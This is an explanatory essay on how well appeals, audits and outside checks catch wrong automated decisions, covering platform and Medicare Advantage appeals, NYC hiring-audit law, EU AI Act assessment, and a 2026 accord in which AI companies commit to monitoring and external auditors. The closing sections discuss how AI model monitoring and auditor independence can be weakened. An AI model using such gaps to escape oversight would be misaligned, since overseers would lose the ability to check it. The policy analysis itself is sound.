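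The result also depends on who appeals. Three organisations that campaign on hate speech and related issues brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed cases, and the body overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. Without those cases, the overall figure would be roughly 54%. Organisations like these know the rules and can select good cases, while an ordinary user may be submitting a dispute for the first time. People can complete the forms in only seven languages, although the disputed content can be in most languages spoken in the EU.

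Platforms don't have to follow the decisions, so a user who wins may see no change. A photographer in Czechia who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got it back on Facebook in March 2026. But Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of cases from the three organisations in which a platform carried out its decision. A decision takes 65 days on average, by which time a post about an election may no longer matter. A useful score would therefore measure how many remedies were completed and how long they took, as well as how many decisions were favourable.

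### What health insurance appeals leave out

US health insurance has better figures on what happens before an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mainly to older people, and often have to approve treatment in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those, so appeals changed about 9% of all denials. Like the platform figures, these don't separate decisions made with AI from the rest.

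An outside check suggests that far fewer than 80% of the original denials were wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS) took a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reviewed the files, whether or not anyone had appealed, and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 of the week's 12,273 denials.

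KFF found that insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in 2019 as well. Applying an 80% rate to all of that week's denials would suggest that about 9,800 were wrong, six times the estimate from the random sample. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because some appeals succeed by adding a missing document. The 13% figure is limited too, because it comes from a small sample and in some cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether the government would consider the denial improper.

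Even so, the lower figure isn't reassuring. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or about 6%. If 13% of that year's denials also met the coverage rules, insurers should have approved about 195,000 of the requests they denied. Even if every reversal corrected one of those mistakes, appeals would have fixed only 44% of them. This is a rough calculation because it combines different years and groups of insurers, but it shows that most mistakes can remain uncorrected even when the reversal rate is high.

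The gap may be especially serious for patients leaving hospital. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. The inspectors were worried about the 82% of denials that weren't appealed, because patients who don't appeal may go without care or pay for it themselves.

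A better appeals process can also make an insurer look worse. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federally run insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This may encourage insurers to take the first appeal more seriously and so reverse more denials. The other two markets have no such automatic review, so their lower rates don't show that insurers there made fewer mistakes.

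The insurers published these percentages under a new federal rule that doesn't require them to publish the number of appeals. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected 10,000 appeals or received none.

A bank could avoid this by publishing the number of refusals, appeals, reversals and completed remedies, and how long they took. To estimate its correction rate, it would also need an outsider to re-examine a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed. If the outsider checked 200 of Lender A's 4,000 refusals and found 25 wrong, the estimate would be 500 wrong refusals, with a 95% range of roughly 320 to 680. The range is wide, but even if only 320 refusals were wrong, Lender A's 60 reversals would have corrected fewer than one in five of them. The outsider would have to check the bank's data against payslips and other evidence from applicants.

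## What outside checks have found where organisations assess themselves

Few rules on AI require an outside check like that one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules on evaluation and verification, with 136 provisions in total. Ninety of these (66%) provide for self-assessment and 30 (22%) allow for an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and count in both groups.

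These figures count rules and don't show how many checks were carried out. One provision may apply to a single agency and another to a whole industry, and 13 of Australia's 25 provisions come from the state of New South Wales. Most of the rules are also weak. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those six require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Most provisions name a kind of test without setting a standard for passing it, so a company could test its own model as the guidance describes and no result would count as a failure.

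Many governments have set up evaluation bodies, but these can rarely act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues counted eleven jurisdictions with such a body, and only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of the most advanced models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it can't require companies to change them.

### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

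Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The Act calls an outside assessor a "notified body", which is an organisation that a member state has approved for the job.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring, education and welfare benefits | The provider |
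| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the official European standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if no such standards exist or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body for riskier products |

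The company that sells the bank its scoring system (first row) reviews its own quality controls and technical documents, declares that the system complies and puts the CE mark on it. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to look at the system first. According to a recital, existing certifiers have most of their experience in product safety and these systems carry different risks, so the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, but the Act sets no date for this.

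A provider can also decide that a system meant for a use listed in Annex III isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it has to document its reasons. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so credit scoring should still count as high-risk. New York City gave employers a similar choice with far fewer limits, and researchers have tried to find out how they used it.

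### What New York City's hiring audits measure

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require outside bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

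The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule also uses. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but the law doesn't require it for age or disability. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although the employer might face a lawsuit under federal discrimination law.

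For tools that give candidates a score instead of a yes or no, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the employer might interview only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 16 are men and four are women. Women would then have a quarter of men's chance of an interview. The published audit would be correct, but a woman who relied on it would wrongly conclude that she had the same chance as a man.

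*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether a bias audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Two bias audits could therefore involve very different work.

They are more specific about independence. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the software vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. But the employer still hires the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of performing these audits, accepts payment by the client only with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. It classes outside contractors' work as self-assessment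 if those safeguards are missing. The audits it proposes also examine how the organisation governs the tool and assesses its risks, which the law doesn't require.

Even a very independent auditor may be unable to examine much of a system. Most employers lease their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that employers and their auditors typically lack access to the vendor's training data and the tool's inner workings. The law puts its duties on the employer, not the vendor.

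### What a missing audit report proves

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for evidence that 391 employers were complying with the law, about five months after it took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The students found published audits for 18 of the 391 employers, but they couldn't tell which employers had to publish one, so the search doesn't show that the other 95% were breaking the law. The compliance rate could have been anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this situation, in which an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't show that any particular employer doesn't.

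If no published report can be found for an employer, the employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have put the report on a page that is hard to find, or it might have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private.

An employer might also have decided that the law doesn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with the CV is outside the law, and a job applicant can't check how recruiters weigh the two.

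This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Perhaps most hiring tools in New York treat these groups fairly evenly, or perhaps employers with lower ratios didn't publish them. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has good reason not to publish, because the audit could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published audits probably show higher ratios than the unpublished ones, but nobody knows how much higher.

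Even if every employer complied with the law, the missing reports show that its design failed. It was supposed to let candidates compare employers and avoid biased tools, but the students couldn't find an audit for 373 of the 391 employers, so candidates for most of these jobs had nothing to compare.

### What the state found when it rechecked the city

A regulator could settle the question by demanding employers' records. But *Null Compliance* reports that the law gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to go looking for violations. Enforcement relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Few candidates would complain about a missing audit, because they would first have to know that the employer used a covered tool.

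The department did review some companies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of the department's work. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found failings including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of bias audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller describing enforcement as "ineffective".

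According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide for employers, the city department that enforces the law had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed.

The gap between one and 17 means that the department's reviews weren't reliable in the sense used earlier, since a second set of reviewers got a very different result. The 17 are only potential violations, and one company could account for several of them, so the figure doesn't show that more than half the companies broke the law. The state's auditors also had to work with a law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them. And 32 companies are too few to conclude much about the whole city, however the department chose them.

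Still, before the state's audit, anyone relying on the department's own figures would have thought violations were rare. The auditors made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt report that the department promised to adopt most of them. Whether the department then finds more violations will be a better test of the audit's effect than the promise.

### Audits of governments' own algorithms

The Comptroller has also checked how New York City oversees the AI that its own agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on a follow-up to a 2023 audit. The follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out the earlier recommendations. One concern was that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean that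 agencies are reporting more of their tools or just using more, and the number listed doesn't show how many are missing.

An auditor can learn more by choosing particular systems and asking for evidence about each. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), which checked each algorithm against basic requirements in areas such as governance, data quality, privacy and security. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

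One of the six was a police system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The police had not checked it for bias. Two other government bodies had paid suppliers to develop and run their algorithms without agreeing with them on who was responsible for what. A questionnaire might have missed both problems, because an agency can sincerely answer that it takes bias seriously or that its supplier handles quality. An auditor who asks to see the bias test or the agreement will find that there isn't one.

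The audit of Dutch government algorithms shows that bodies with legal duties, professional staff and plenty of paperwork could run important systems without basic controls, and that an outsider with access could find this out. It doesn't give a failure rate for the whole government, because it covered only nine algorithms, which the audit office picked for scrutiny.

### Scoring companies from their published documents

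Many outsiders have no such access, so they score what companies publish. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

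The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

A zero for internal audit means that the company's framework doesn't commit it to involving internal auditors, though it may still have some. A bank that left its internal auditors out of its published AI policy would get the same zero, even though banking regulators require it to have them. A score can also be too high, because a company could describe an excellent audit team that never examines a model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

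The grading is still easy to check, because Stelling and colleagues give their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. A company that disagrees can point to a sentence the researchers overlooked. They also found frameworks whose commitments had become weaker or vaguer over time, often without a clear explanation. A reader can identify such changes from the documents alone, along with phrases such as "may consider", which leave a company free to do nothing.

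Vague wording can also reduce a company's legal risk. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework. A company that promises an external audit every six months would probably get a better grade, but it would also risk a fine if it missed one. That risk is much lower if the company promises only to "consider" audits "as appropriate".

Rashid Mushkani's AI Pluralism Index (2025) handles missing evidence better. It scores AI developers and their systems on how far the people affected can influence them, and on inclusivity, transparency and accountability. Its evidence comes from public material and independent evaluations. If the evidence doesn't show whether a developer follows a practice, the index records the answer as unknown and reports two scores, one that counts unknowns as zeros and one that leaves them out.

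For example, an assessor might look for 20 practices at the bank and find evidence that it follows six and doesn't follow two. The other twelve are unknown:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score with unknowns as zero | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Score from known answers only | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Coverage | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% |

The bank might follow anywhere from six to 18 of the practices, or 30% to 90%. Readers couldn't see this range from a single published score of 30% or 75%, but they can see from the coverage figure that the assessor couldn't answer most of the questions. The 30% is a safe minimum only if the evidence for the six practices is true. If that evidence is the bank's own web pages, the bank can raise its score by writing more of them.

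Such scores measure what a company discloses. They can show that it has promised little, or less than it did the year before, but checking whether it keeps its promises requires access to its internal operations.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six of the largest American technology companies agreed to external assessment of their AI controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.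 The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on the first deadlines, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house safety monitoring team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published schedule for introducing technical controls |
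| End of January 2027 | Its own minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, a first compliance review by independent board members |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

The order of the dates is also odd, because auditors need requirements to check against, but the companies don't have to have minimum standards until a month after they hire their auditors. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these will be "minimum internal standards", so an auditor could end up checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which may eventually give auditors firmer requirements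 to check against.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

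Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter rules on qualifications it already has. Another professional auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the gap they describe is real. The Accord covers some of the most powerful AI systems in the world, yet it doesn't define independence, while New York City's law does so for hiring software alone.

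Others have proposed their own definitions. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, an AI company can't own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie payment to the findings. The evaluator must also have full editorial control.

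Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one signatory's approach, under which evaluators need expertise in advanced models, shouldn't hold equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so the open letter's conditions might rule it out, depending on what counts as significant business. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

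The Forum's longer document on independence, AEF-1, includes a check on employment, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. On this reading, someone could leave an AI company in March, evaluate it in April and start work there again in June. New York City's rule has a similar weakness, since it considers an auditor's employment only during the audit. Bak-Coleman also objects that the Forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

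Regulators could close most of these loopholes with longer waiting periods and fuller disclosure. But an evaluator could still go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back, a problem Bak-Coleman also raises. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and nothing in the published deadlines prevents the company from replacing a strict one.
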